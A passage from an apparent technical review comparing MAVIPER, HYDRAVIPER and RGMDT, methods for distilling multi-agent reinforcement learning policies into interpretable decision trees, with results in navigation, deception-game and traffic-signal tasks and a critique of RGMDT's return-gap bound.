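| Adversary: success rate | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Predators: collisions (higher is better) | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 0.26 | 3.90 |
| Prey: collisions (lower is better) | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 2.40 | 1.11 |

MAVIPER's defenders were 0.44 ahead of IVIPER's. The MAVIPER defenders' success rate stayed between 76 and 79 per cent against all five adversaries, even though one of them almost never found the real target. An adversary can do little to stop defenders from covering both targets, so the 0.44 lead is good evidence of coordination but weak evidence of robustness.

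The adversary's success rate is more informative, because it also reflects how much the defenders reveal about which target is real. The expert adversary reached the real target in 62 per cent of episodes against expert defenders, 71 per cent against MAVIPER's defenders and 77 per cent against IVIPER's. By this measure, MAVIPER leads IVIPER by 6 percentage points instead of 44. Its trees are easier to read than the experts they replaced.

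MAVIPER's predators caught more prey than any other decision-tree predators did against every prey team. Its prey had the fewest collisions of any decision-tree prey against the three strongest pairs of predators, but not against the two weakest. The results in this environment varied widely, so the small differences between prey teams may be due to chance.

### When opponents can adapt

None of these opponents had trained against the trees they faced. An opponent that trains against a team of trees may find situations in which the trees act badly, even if they earn as much reward as the experts against every existing opponent.

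Tang and colleagues separate these two kinds of loss. Let J_i be agent i's expected return when all agents follow a given set of policies. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when the copies replace the experts and nobody changes plan:

value gap = max_i [ J_i(experts) − J_i(copies) ].

When all the agents share one reward, this is the return gap. The regret gap is the increase in regret, the most that any one agent could gain by departing from the plan:

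regret gap = regret(copies) − regret(experts).

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the value gap and the regret gap with a navigation app trained to imitate an older version. If all drivers follow the new app's directions, the value gap shows whether any of them is worse off than before. But drivers can ignore the app, and the regret gap shows whether they have more reason to do so than they had with the older version.

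The paper's main result is that a value gap of zero guarantees almost nothing about the regret gap. The proof is the game in the previous section, where the copy has a value gap of zero but a large regret gap.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen to a team of defenders. Suppose the adversary's usual plan earns it 10 against the expert defenders and 10 against the trees. If it instead waits to see where the defenders go, it earns 11 against the experts and 18 against the trees. Its gain from changing plan against the trees can be split into three parts, following Tang and colleagues:

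18 − 10 = (18 − 11) + (11 − 10) + (10 − 10).

The last part, the difference under the usual plan, is zero. The middle part is a weakness the trees inherited from the experts. The remaining 7 comes from situations that arise only once the adversary waits, so a test against the usual adversary would not detect it. It is also the regret gap if no agent has a better deviation.

Joint performance ratios have the same limitation, since they compare returns against fixed opponents. They are reasonable for Cooperative Navigation, where there is no opponent and one operator can control all the agents. In Physical Deception, however, a ratio of 0.84 describes only how well the trees do against one particular adversary.

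Milani and colleagues ran one test with opponents that adapt. They froze a team of trees in Physical Deception, trained a new neural opponent against it with MADDPG, and measured how much better this opponent did than the previous one. MAVIPER's defenders allowed the smallest improvement of any tree defenders at every depth. Among the adversaries, Imitation DT's tree did best. Training may not find the best possible opponent, so the trees could be weaker than the test suggests. Estimating the regret gap would also require running the same test on the neural defenders, to separate the trees' new weaknesses from those they inherited.

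### Guarantees against new opponents

Recording more expert play does not solve the problem. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove that any method that learns only from recordings will produce an exploitable copy in some game, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how actions change the state.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, identify conditions under which copying is safe. They assume that the experts form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its policy alone. If the experts also visit every possible state, an exact copy of their behaviour is an equilibrium too. For inexact copies, Bergerault and colleagues prove a simple bound when each expert's policy is the best one whatever the other agents do. No agent can then gain more than

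2nε / (1 − γ)²

by departing from the copies, where n is the number of agents, γ is the discount factor and ε measures how far the copies' action probabilities differ from the experts'. If each policy always picks a single action, ε is twice the share of situations in which the worst copy disagrees with its expert.

For small trees, this bound is too loose to help. With two agents, a discount factor of 0.95 and trees that disagree with their experts in 5 per cent of situations, ε is 0.1 and the bound is 160. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1, no agent could gain more than 40. The bound drops below 40 only when the trees disagree with their experts in fewer than 1.25 per cent of situations, which is hard to achieve with 16 leaves. The condition on the experts also fails in tasks that need coordination, because the best target for one defender depends on which target the other covers.

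Querying the experts is more promising. BLADES, by Tang and colleagues, does so for every departure that any agent could make. Its bound on the regret gap grows only in proportion to the length of the episode, provided that the experts can recover from a single departure with limited loss. However, Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of possible departures grows exponentially with the number of states. Their own algorithm, MAIL-BRO, avoids this with a procedure that finds an opponent's best response. The number of queries it needs grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the largest gain from departing that the user will accept. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many queries. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) reduces this growth to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many, but the number also grows with the cube of the number of states. These counts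 do not apply directly to environments where agents move continuously.

One could extend MAVIPER by training a new opponent against the trees in each round and adding the situations it creates, labeled by the experts, to the shared dataset. Milani and colleagues trained such opponents only for testing.

Even then, the labels could be poor. The theory assumes that the experts act well everywhere, but a neural defender has learned only from the situations it encountered in training. If an adversary behaves in a completely new way, the defender will still output an action for the tree to copy, and that action may be bad.

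## HYDRAVIPER: shared training data and traffic signals

MAVIPER coordinates a team's trees while they grow, which is slow because every new level requires predictions about all the other trees. HYDRAVIPER instead coordinates the trees through the choice of training data. Chen and colleagues, including three of MAVIPER's developers, published it in October 2025.

HYDRAVIPER starts from the same inputs as MAVIPER. Each round has three steps:

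1. Collect and label new records as MAVIPER does, with every agent following its latest tree.
2. Give each record one weight for the whole team, and draw one training set in proportion to these weights.
3. Use CART to fit each agent's tree to that training set separately.

After the last round, HYDRAVIPER selects the best team in test rollouts, as MAVIPER does.

The weight of a record x for team Z is

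w_Z(x) = Q̄_Z(x, a*) − min Q̄_Z(x, a_Z, a*_−Z).

Here Q̄_Z is the average of the team members' Q-values, and a* is the experts' joint action. The minimum is over every joint action a_Z the team could take, while agents outside the team take their experts' actions (a*_−Z). The weight is therefore the difference in Q̄_Z between the experts' joint action and the team's worst joint action.

IVIPER and MAVIPER give each agent its own weights and training set. HYDRAVIPER trains teammates on the same records, so their trees should tend to make mistakes in the same situations. In the earlier two-target example, mistakes did much less harm when the agents made them in the same states than when they made them in different states.

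### Three situations, three weights

In a small invented example of how the three methods' weights differ, two agents each choose between their expert's action and one alternative. They share a Q-value of 10 if things go well and 0 if they go badly. MAVIPER's average counts both of the teammate's actions equally.

- **The agents must split up.** There are two targets, and the experts go to different ones. The Q-value is 0 if both agents choose the same target.
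- **Agent 1 alone decides.** The Q-value is 0 if agent 1 departs from its expert, whatever agent 2 does.
- **Only a double error hurts.** One guard is enough to hold a door, so the Q-value is 0 only if both agents leave it.

| Situation | IVIPER's weight for agent 1 | MAVIPER's weight for agent 1 | HYDRAVIPER's weight for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents must split up | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 1 alone decides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
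| Only a double error hurts | 0 | 5 | 10 |

IVIPER assumes that agent 2 acts as an expert. Agent 2 would then stay at the door, so agent 1 can do no harm by leaving. The situation therefore gets a weight of 0, and agent 1's tree never trains on it. If agent 2's tree never trains on it either, for the same reason, both guards may walk away.

MAVIPER's weight of 5 for splitting up is the average of two cases. If agent 2 goes to its own target, agent 1's wrong choice makes the outcome worse by 10. If agent 2 goes to the wrong target, agent 1's expert action already leads to the worst outcome, so the difference is 0. MAVIPER therefore samples the situation that needs coordination half as often as the one that agent 1 decides alone, and a small tree may have no splits left for the coordination.

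HYDRAVIPER ignores only situations where no joint action makes a difference, and its weight does not depend on whose action matters. When only agent 1's action matters, IVIPER and MAVIPER would both give agent 2 a weight of 0, but HYDRAVIPER gives it 10. Agent 2's tree may then waste splits on copying an expert action that has no effect.

The weight also doesn't account for how likely the worst joint action is. If agent 2 errs independently in 10 per cent of cases, a correct action by agent 1 yields on average 8 more than a wrong one when the agents must split up, 10 more when agent 1 alone decides the outcome, and 1 more when only a double error lowers the return. IVIPER's weights are closest to these values. If agent 2 errs in 30 per cent of cases, the values are 4, 10 and 3, and MAVIPER's weights are closest. HYDRAVIPER's equal weights don't fit either set of values well.

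Even so, the team weight works better in practice than IVIPER's. *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation* (Chen, 2025) reports an ablation in which replacing HYDRAVIPER's weights with IVIPER's worsened results in all four test environments, most clearly in Cooperative Navigation. The calculation above may undervalue the team weight because it treats the agents' errors as independent, while agents that train on the same records probably make related errors.

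### Where the rollouts go

IVIPER and MAVIPER run the same number of rollouts in every round. Early trees are poor, so many of their rollouts reach situations that the finished trees will rarely meet. HYDRAVIPER is therefore designed to save rollouts for later rounds.

It does this by counting the records whose weight is at or below a small threshold ε. In these records, even the worst joint action barely lowers the team's expected return, so they are of little use for training. Chen and colleagues prove that a record with a weight of zero keeps that weight in every later round, because the weight depends only on the recorded situation, the experts and their Q-values, none of which change.

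The next round runs just enough rollouts to replace the low-weight records, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose a rollout has 25 steps and the experts' first 50 rollouts produce 1,250 records, of which 300 have low weights. The second round then runs 300 / 25 = 12 rollouts. If 24 per cent of the new records also have low weights, the number of low-weight records rises to 372 and the third round runs 15 rollouts. At the same rate, the fourth and fifth rounds run 19 and 24. Once the rollout budget is used up, later rounds draw new training sets from the existing data.

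Choosing the final team also takes many rollouts. HYDRAVIPER treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Each candidate team is a machine and each test rollout is a coin. After a few rollouts for every team, the next rollout always goes to the team with the highest score:

score = average return so far + √(c ln B / n),

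where B is the total number of test rollouts, n is the number this team has had, and c sets how much uncertainty counts. With B at 5,000 and c at 4, a team that averages 7.5 over 100 rollouts scores about 8.1. A team that averages 7.0 over only 18 rollouts scores about 8.4, so it gets the next one. Teams that are clearly bad soon stop using up rollouts.

The usual guarantee for this rule would require c to be about 220 in Cooperative Navigation, but a value of 4 worked best. Chen and colleagues suggest that returns vary far less in practice than they could in theory.

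When the budget B is small, the rule has few rollouts left to allocate after its first step, which gives each team 2 ln B rollouts, rounded up. For 100 teams and a budget of 5,000, this step takes 1,800 rollouts and leaves 3,200. The two main traffic budgets are 1,000 and 100 test rollouts. With 1,000, the first step would take 1,400, so the traffic experiments cannot have followed the published rule exactly and stayed within budget. With 100, each team can have only one rollout.

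Chen and colleagues write that either of these two savings is generally enough to improve the results in the ablation, while Chen concludes that both are necessary in most cases. They agree that the main benefit is more consistent results from run to run.

### Dividing a large team

Finding the worst joint action takes far more computation in large teams, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the agents into clusters and treat each cluster as a team. The seven traffic lights in the Ingolstadt corridor have 1,944 joint actions. With two clusters, the larger one has 72 joint actions and the other must have 27, since 72 × 27 = 1,944. Each record then needs 72 + 27 = 99 evaluations instead of 1,944.

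One way to form the clusters is to split the road network into two connected parts of similar size. Another is to measure how much each agent's worst action would lower every other agent's Q-value, and to group agents that strongly influence each other. The influence method gave the best results and sometimes grouped intersections that are not next to each other. Both methods kept queues about as short as without clustering and reduced the runtime by up to 47 per cent. Random clusters gave much less consistent results.

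Clustering brings back one of IVIPER's weaknesses, because HYDRAVIPER selects each cluster's trees in tests where the agents outside the cluster follow their experts. The two halves of the final team may therefore come from different rounds, and they are not selected together. This did no visible harm in Ingolstadt, but it could matter in a task where the clusters depend more on each other.

### Results at depth four

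Chen and colleagues compared the three methods in Cooperative Navigation, Physical Deception and two simulated road corridors. They ran each method for 100 rounds on each of ten random seeds, building trees of depth four. The main budget was 5,000 training and 5,000 test rollouts in the first two environments, and 1,000 of each in the road corridors. They also ran HYDRAVIPER on a small budget, with 500 training and 1,500 test rollouts in the first two environments and 100 of each in the road corridors. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

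| Environment and measure | Experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation: penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 ± 1.7 | 160.9 ± 4.3 | 144.4 ± 2.1 | 144.5 ± 2.7 | 144.8 ± 2.1 |
| Physical Deception: defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.2 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.5 | 7.1 ± 0.8 |
| Cologne: queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 ± 2.5 | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 16.7 ± 1.5 | 18.8 ± 3.7 |
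| Ingolstadt: queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 ± 1.1 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 21.9 ± 1.6 |

In Cooperative Navigation, replacing the experts with IVIPER's trees adds 38.2 to the penalty. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER, which coordinate the trees, each remove about 43 per cent of this increase. Trees fitted to recorded expert play do far worse than IVIPER's, with a penalty of 221.2. Milani and colleagues found no such advantage for IVIPER at this tree depth, possibly because they measured only distances to the landmarks, while this penalty also counts collisions.

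### Would deeper trees close the gap?

Chen and colleagues varied the tree depth from two to five in Cooperative Navigation, using the small budget. Trees of depth four did better than shallower ones, as expected, but also slightly better than trees of depth five. The same pattern appeared in the other three environments. Chen and colleagues suspect that the small budget doesn't provide enough data to coordinate the deeper trees.

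The results at depth four are consistent with this. Ten times as many training rollouts only reduced the penalty from 144.8 to 144.5, so more data alone hardly helps trees of that size. More depth alone does not help either, at least on the small budget. The obvious next test is to increase both together, and until someone does, we can't conclude that depth four is best for these tasks. Depth four is convenient for people who want to read the trees, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether anyone understands them.

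### Two road corridors

The traffic environments are closer to real use. Each agent controls one intersection and picks a signal phase, which lets vehicles from some lanes through. The Cologne corridor has three intersections and 4,494 vehicles in a morning rush hour, and the Ingolstadt corridor has seven intersections and 3,031 vehicles in an afternoon rush hour. According to Chen and colleagues, these seven agents were the largest coordinated team to which anyone had applied interpretable multi-agent reinforcement learning.

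The HYDRAVIPER paper includes one of the Ingolstadt trees, which has ten tests. Each test compares the number of vehicles waiting to make a particular movement with a threshold. The first test counts westbound vehicles waiting to turn left from the side street. If there are fewer than two, the tree mostly serves the north-south traffic on the main road. Otherwise, it mostly serves turning traffic from the side street.

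MAVIPER's average queues were longer than IVIPER's in both corridors, the reverse of the result in Cooperative Navigation. The confidence intervals overlap, but MAVIPER also did worse in nine of the twelve combinations of corridor and budget that Chen and colleagues tried. Part of the reason may be its rule for removing records, which in the original experiments discarded any record that more than one tree would get wrong. If seven trees each match their experts in 80 per cent of records, and their errors are independent, this rule would discard 42 per cent of the data. With three trees, as in Cologne, it would discard only 10 per cent, so it doesn't explain the poor result there.

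Coordination may matter less in the traffic task. The experts come from MPLight, which trains one network and uses it at every intersection. According to *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), each MPLight agent works without observing its neighbours. If the Q-values came from such a network, they would depend only on each agent's own action. HYDRAVIPER's team weight would then be the average of IVIPER's individual weights and would contain no information about how the agents' actions combine. Chen and colleagues' formulas are for Q-values that depend on every agent's action, so the traffic results are good evidence for the team weight only if the experts' Q-values did.

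### Runtimes

HYDRAVIPER's clearest advantage over MAVIPER is speed.

| Environment | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 41 minutes | 5.9 hours | 3.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Physical Deception | 34 minutes | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Cologne | 9.4 hours | 10.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| Ingolstadt | 21.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

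In Cooperative Navigation, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's penalty in about a hundredth of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that speed matters when people supervise the trees, because the supervisors will want to correct a fault and quickly build a new version.

IVIPER's trees can be built in parallel, but the timings probably do not include that saving, since only one experiment ran at a time. If the work were split evenly over seven processors, IVIPER's 21.1 hours in Ingolstadt would become about 3 hours, roughly the same as HYDRAVIPER's time. MAVIPER's trees are harder to build in parallel because they depend on each other while they grow.

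### How a copy can beat its teacher

HYDRAVIPER's trees had shorter average queues than the experts in both corridors, though the difference in Cologne could be due to chance. In Ingolstadt, the trees' average queue was 1.1 to 4.5 vehicles shorter across all six budgets. IVIPER's trees also beat the experts there at the main budget, so trees can outperform the experts they copy without HYDRAVIPER's team weight.

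Selection is a likely cause of the trees' shorter queues, as it can be with VIPER. HYDRAVIPER keeps the best of up to 100 teams, and in traffic it judges them by a return that depends on total queue length, the measure reported in the table. The expert was not selected this way. Luck in the selection tests cannot explain the result, because the reported queues come from new rollouts. The results in Ingolstadt offer some support for this explanation. The trees' confidence interval lay entirely below the experts' at all four budgets with at least 500 test rollouts, but overlapped with it at both budgets with only 100.

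The expert may also have been trained for a slightly different goal. By default, MPLight's reward favors low pressure, the difference between the queues upstream and downstream of an intersection, so a tree selected for short queues might have an advantage. But training on pressure does not necessarily make queues longer. In *LightSim* (2026), which introduces a simple traffic simulator, signals trained on pressure had a queue penalty a third lower than signals trained on queue length. The expert also does not seem undertrained, since Chen and colleagues gave MPLight 500 episodes, five times the usual number in the benchmark that the two corridors come from.

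A third possibility is that simplification removes some of the teacher's mistakes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports trees that outperformed a neural network and suggests several reasons. The network was only partly trained and chose its actions at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes picked a poor one, while the trees always picked the same action in the same state. The trees also learned only from states in which the grid was under strain, much as HYDRAVIPER favours situations where the team's actions matter. Always picking the teacher's most probable action can help or hurt, because that action need not be the most valuable one, as *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) points out. Removing this randomness is also unlikely to explain the traffic result, because methods like MPLight normally pick the action with the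 highest estimated Q-value anyway.

Results from single-agent tasks suggest that a decision tree gains most over its teacher when the teacher is weak. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree that copied a weak teacher in a lunar-landing game scored 233, while the teacher scored 149. In a version of the game with continuous controls, a better teacher scored 262 and its tree scored 236. On the half-cheetah robot, the tree scored 5,023 and its teacher scored 8,898. A tree can smooth out a clumsy policy, but it performs much worse than its teacher when the teacher's skill depends on fine control.

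To test whether selection or simplification explains the trees' advantage over MPLight, one could save 100 versions of MPLight during training and choose among them with the same test rollouts that HYDRAVIPER uses. Selection would explain most of the advantage if the best version matched the trees, while simplification would be the better explanation if the trees still performed better.

Either way, the advantage applies only to ordinary rush-hour traffic. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo et al., 2025) found that decentralised pressure-based controllers perform much worse when an incident blocks part of the road. MPLight is one of these controllers, and a tree trained to copy it learns from its actions during incidents too.

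## RGMDT: a bound on what a small tree loses

None of the methods so far lets a user predict how much return a team will lose if each tree is limited to, say, four leaves. *RGMDT* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) aims to bound this loss, called the return gap, for a fixed number of leaves, and to build trees that keep the bound low. RGMDT is short for return-gap-minimising decision tree. Its trees did well in small mazes, and the idea behind them is sound for a single agent. But the bound for teams has serious problems and, as stated, is false for some teams.

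### Grouping observations by their Q-values

A tree takes the same action in every observation that reaches a given leaf, so its losses depend on which observations share a leaf. Here are three invented observations for a single agent:

| Observation | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

If A and C share a leaf, the tree can go left in both and lose nothing. If A and B share a leaf and occur equally often, the best single choice is left, which averages 8.5. An agent that could tell A from B would average 9.5, so sharing a leaf lowers the average by 1.0.

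RGMDT looks for groupings that lose little by treating each row as a vector and comparing directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A and C point in the same direction, so their distance is 0, even though the values in C are half as large. The distance between A and B is 0.067.

In a team, the vector for agent j's observation is much longer because it has an entry for each combination of the teammates' observations and all the agents' actions. Each entry is weighted by how likely those teammates' observations are.

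The idea comes from earlier work on communication, *RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023), in which each agent compresses its observation into a short label and sends it to its teammates. Observations with similar Q-value vectors get the same label. In the paper's worked example, agent 2 has four possible observations but can send only one bit. *RGMComm* reports that this loses 0.36 out of an average return of about 39.1, but the Q-values printed in the paper imply a loss of at least 1.1. Two of the observations that share a label are only 0.03 apart, yet in one situation agent 1's best action is different for each. A small distance limits the loss from using the same action for both observations, but it doesn't guarantee that their best actions are the same.

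### The bound for a team

For a team of n agents, Chen, Mei and colleagues state that

J(experts) − J(trees) ≤ O( √( ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1) ) · n · Q_max ).

- **J** is the average reward per step, so this return gap is per step and not per episode.
- **L** is the maximum number of leaves in each tree.
- **ε** is the average cosine distance between an observation's vector and the mean vector of its leaf. Observations count in proportion to how often they occur.
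- **Q_max** is the length of the longest Q-value vector.
- **O(...)** means "at most some constant times", and the constant has no stated value.

The experts in this formula are an ideal team in which every agent sees all the agents' observations, while each tree sees only its own agent's observations.

The proof replaces one expert at a time:

1. Give agent 1 a tree and leave everyone else unchanged. As in the analysis of VIPER, the lost return is the Q-value lost by the tree's actions, averaged over the situations the new team visits.
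2. Within a leaf, the expert can take the best action for each observation, while the tree takes the action that is best on average. The loss is the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the averages, which is 9.5 − 8.5 when A and B share a leaf.
3. Split each vector into a part that points along the leaf's mean vector and a part at right angles to it. The parts along the mean all favour the same action, so only the parts at right angles can cause a loss. Their length is the vector's length times sin θ, which is at most √(2ε) for a vector at cosine distance ε from the mean.
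4. Average over all the leaves. One agent's tree then costs at most a constant times √ε · Q_max.
5. Replace agent 2, then agent 3, and so on. Each of the n replacements adds at most the same amount, which gives the factor n.

For the leaf with A and B, ε is about 0.017 and Q_max is 11.7, so the third step limits the loss to about 2.15. The true loss is 1.0.

The fifth step needs a more careful argument. Once agent 1 uses a tree, the experts' Q-values no longer describe the team's returns, so ε for agent 2 should be computed from the Q-values of the partly converted team, but the theorem uses a single ε for all the agents.

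### Cosine distance is not a metric

Chen, Mei and colleagues also state, as a lemma, that cosine distance turns the observations into a metric space. But cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance from the first to the last is 1, while the detour through the second is about 0.586, or 0.293 for each half.

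The RGMDT appendix says that the triangle inequality "may not strictly apply" and suggests the term "pseudometric space" instead. That term doesn't fit either, because a pseudometric allows two different points to be at distance 0, as A and C are, but must still satisfy the triangle inequality.

Cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality because, for vectors of length 1, it is half the squared straight-line distance, and squared distances can violate the inequality even on a number line. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the example of the points 0, 1 and 2, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. Either of two related measures can be used instead. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains that the angle itself is a metric,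 and *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) states that the square root of the cosine distance is one too.

The lemma is wrong, but nothing else in the paper depends on it. The proof of the bound only compares each vector with the mean of its own leaf and never combines two distances to limit a third. The algorithm uses cosine distance to find each vector's nearest neighbours, and the angle between vectors would give the same neighbours.

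An experiment by Chen, Mei and colleagues also suggests that the method's success depends little on whether its distance measure is a metric. They replaced cosine distance with straight-line distance and with Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences between entries), both of which are true metrics. The mean reward fell from 11.65 with cosine distance to 5.67 with Manhattan and 3.66 with straight-line distance, and the agents with straight-line distance failed to reach the target.

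### The term for tree size

The term containing L is a more serious problem, because the paper gives three versions of it. This table lists the factor that multiplies √ε in each version.

| Where it appears | Factor | 4 leaves | 32 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 1 / √(log₂(L + 1) − 1) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Proof in the appendix | 1 / (log₂ L + 1) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Experiments section | √(log₂ L + 1) | 1.73 | 2.45 |

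The first two versions of the bound shrink as the tree grows, and the third increases. None of them follows from the proof. The steps above establish a bound of √ε · Q_max for one agent, which Chen, Mei and colleagues then divide by the number of rounds in which the tree grew, without giving a reason. They note that a completely lopsided tree, which they call the worst case, takes L − 1 rounds, so dividing by the number of rounds would give the worst case the tightest bound.

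The division cannot be right in general. Suppose a tree has two leaves and loses some return. Splitting each leaf again on a feature unrelated to the task gives new leaves with the same mixture of observations as the old ones, so ε and the lost return stay the same, but the theorem's bound falls. With enough of these splits, the bound falls below the actual loss.

The bound in *RGMComm* has no such term. It is a constant times √ε · n · Q_max, which is also the safer version to use for trees. Tree size still affects this bound, because more leaves allow purer groups and so a smaller ε.

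Even this version doesn't give a number, because it depends on an unknown constant that converts the length of a vector into a limit on the return. If the teammates can have B different combinations of observations, the constant may have to be as large as √B, and B grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Q_max tends to shrink as B grows, since the weights are spread over more entries, so the product may stay moderate. Chen, Mei and colleagues plot ε and the return gap for trees with 8, 16 and 32 leaves and conclude that the gap is within the bound. The plot can't confirm this, because any measured gap would be within the bound if the constant were large enough. It does show ε and the gap falling together, which fits the idea of grouping by Q-values.

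### What a tree cannot see

The largest problem comes from reusing a proof about messages. The proof calculates the return a tree can get in a leaf by taking the best action separately for each combination of the teammates' observations. This is valid in *RGMComm*, where the agents who act on a label also have their own observations, but a tree that acts alone doesn't know what its teammates see.

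Suppose agent 2 sees a coin, agent 1 doesn't, and the team earns 1 whenever agent 1 names the right side. The ideal experts see everything and always earn 1. Agent 1's observations are unrelated to the coin, so they all have the same vector. Agent 2's tree can use one leaf for heads and one for tails. Every observation then matches the mean of its leaf exactly, so ε is 0 and the bound implies the trees lose nothing. But agent 1's tree has to guess, so the team earns 0.5 on average.

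The problem disappears in this example if the experts also act only on their own observations, as MADDPG's do, because agent 1's expert would then have to guess too. For such experts, a similar proof seems to work for one agent at a time, because observations with similar vectors also have similar Q-values when averaged over what the teammates might see. The next section covers a different bound for teams, which starts from fidelity.

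### Growing each tree against the others

RGMDT adds one level at a time to the trees, in turn, as MAVIPER does. For each agent, a round has four steps:

1. Draw recorded situations from the replay buffer, the store of experience from the experts' training. Combine them with the observations that the teammates have most often.
2. Look up the teammates' actions in their current trees, or in their experts if they have no trees yet, and get the Q-values for these actions from the critic.
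3. Train a small neural network to sort the agent's observations into groups with similar Q-value vectors. A second term in its training objective favours groups of even size and clear membership.
4. Split the tree's current end points so that observations from different groups go different ways. The new tree immediately replaces the old one when the next agent takes its turn.

The grouping network only labels the data, and the finished policy consists of the trees alone. If agent 1's tree has merged two situations and now acts the same way in both, agent 2's next split accounts for this.

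As in the VIPER family, the critic assumes expert play after the current step. Unlike those methods, RGMDT never runs the trees to collect new data. The ε in the bound is an average over the situations the trees visit, but the algorithm reduces an average over the replay buffer. The two averages can differ because the trees may reach situations that are rare in the buffer, which is the problem that led to DAgger. Chen, Mei and colleagues list resampling as future work.

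RGMDT also describes the vectors differently in the proof and the algorithm. The proof needs Q-values for all of an agent's possible actions, but the algorithm, as printed, uses only the Q-value of the action that the agent's current policy chooses. If the expert earns 10 by going left in one observation and 10 by going right in another, the two observations would look identical, although they need opposite actions. The software may handle this better, but a reimplementation from the text alone would probably fail.

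### Two and three agents in a maze

The team experiments use a maze version of Predator-prey. Two or three agents have to reach a target at the same moment without hitting obstacles, and they can't see the target or each other. Chen, Mei and colleagues compared RGMDT with MAVIPER and with trees fitted to recorded expert play, which included single CART trees and ensembles that combine the outputs of many trees.

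With two leaves per tree, RGMDT's pair completed the task and all the baselines failed. With three agents and four leaves, RGMDT was the only method to succeed. With four or more leaves, its rewards came close to those of the neural experts.

A tree with two leaves can choose between only two actions, but this matters less than it might seem in the two-agent maze that Chen, Mei and colleagues illustrate. The main target is in the upper left corner, so an agent can reach it using only "up" and "left". The trees can also encode the target's position if it stays the same from episode to episode, but Cooperative Navigation doesn't allow such shortcuts.

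The ablation shows which parts of the method mattered in a team task.

| Version | Mean reward | Completed the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Full RGMDT | 41.95 ± 3.08 | Yes |
| Without growing the trees in turn | 16.29 ± 4.72 | No |
| Without grouping by Q-value vectors | 23.85 ± 2.23 | No |
| CART instead of RGMDT's splits | 26.16 ± 3.74 | No |
| Random forest instead of RGMDT's splits | 21.59 ± 3.81 | No |
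| Extra trees instead of RGMDT's splits | 36.79 ± 2.15 | Yes |
| Gradient boosting instead of RGMDT's splits | 37.76 ± 2.42 | Yes |

Removing the alternating growth reduced the reward most, by about 60 per cent. This supports the suggestion from MAVIPER's results that a team's trees have to adapt to one another. The type of split also mattered a great deal. Only two of the variants with a different type completed the task, and both were ensembles, which are much harder to read than a single tree. The one variant that kept a single tree with ordinary one-feature tests failed.

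### One robot, and more data that did not help

According to the abstract of *RGMDT*, the method significantly outperforms other tree methods on tasks like D4RL, a collection of standard datasets for reinforcement learning. The evidence is a table of rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so it covers a single agent.

| Method | 80,000 samples, 40 nodes | 80,000 samples, 64 nodes | 800,000 samples, 40 nodes | 800,000 samples, 64 nodes |
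|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGMDT | 567 ± 160 | 777 ± 150 | 467 ± 135 | 459 ± 98 |
| CART | 443 ± 153 | 449 ± 154 | 458 ± 131 | 461 ± 90 |
| Random forest | 346 ± 178 | 453 ± 135 | 456 ± 124 | 490 ± 72 |
| Extra trees | 197 ± 148 | 449 ± 119 | 441 ± 138 | 452 ± 83 |

RGMDT has a clear lead only with the smaller dataset. With 800,000 samples and 40 nodes, it is 9 points ahead of CART, but the standard deviations are around 130. With 64 nodes, both CART and the random forest score higher, although the paper bolds RGMDT's result as the best.

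RGMDT also did worse with more data, which is odd. With 64 nodes, its reward fell from 777 to 459 when it had ten times as many samples. Chen, Mei and colleagues present this as a strength, a gain of 69 per cent from using the smaller dataset. A method that had found the right groups should still find them with more examples, so chance or an unstable grouping network seems a more likely explanation. They ran each experiment only three to five times. The table has no score for the expert, so the return gap can't be calculated from it.

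### Few leaves, but long tests

Unlike CART, which tests one feature at a time, RGMDT compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold:

w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + ... + w_d o_d < p.

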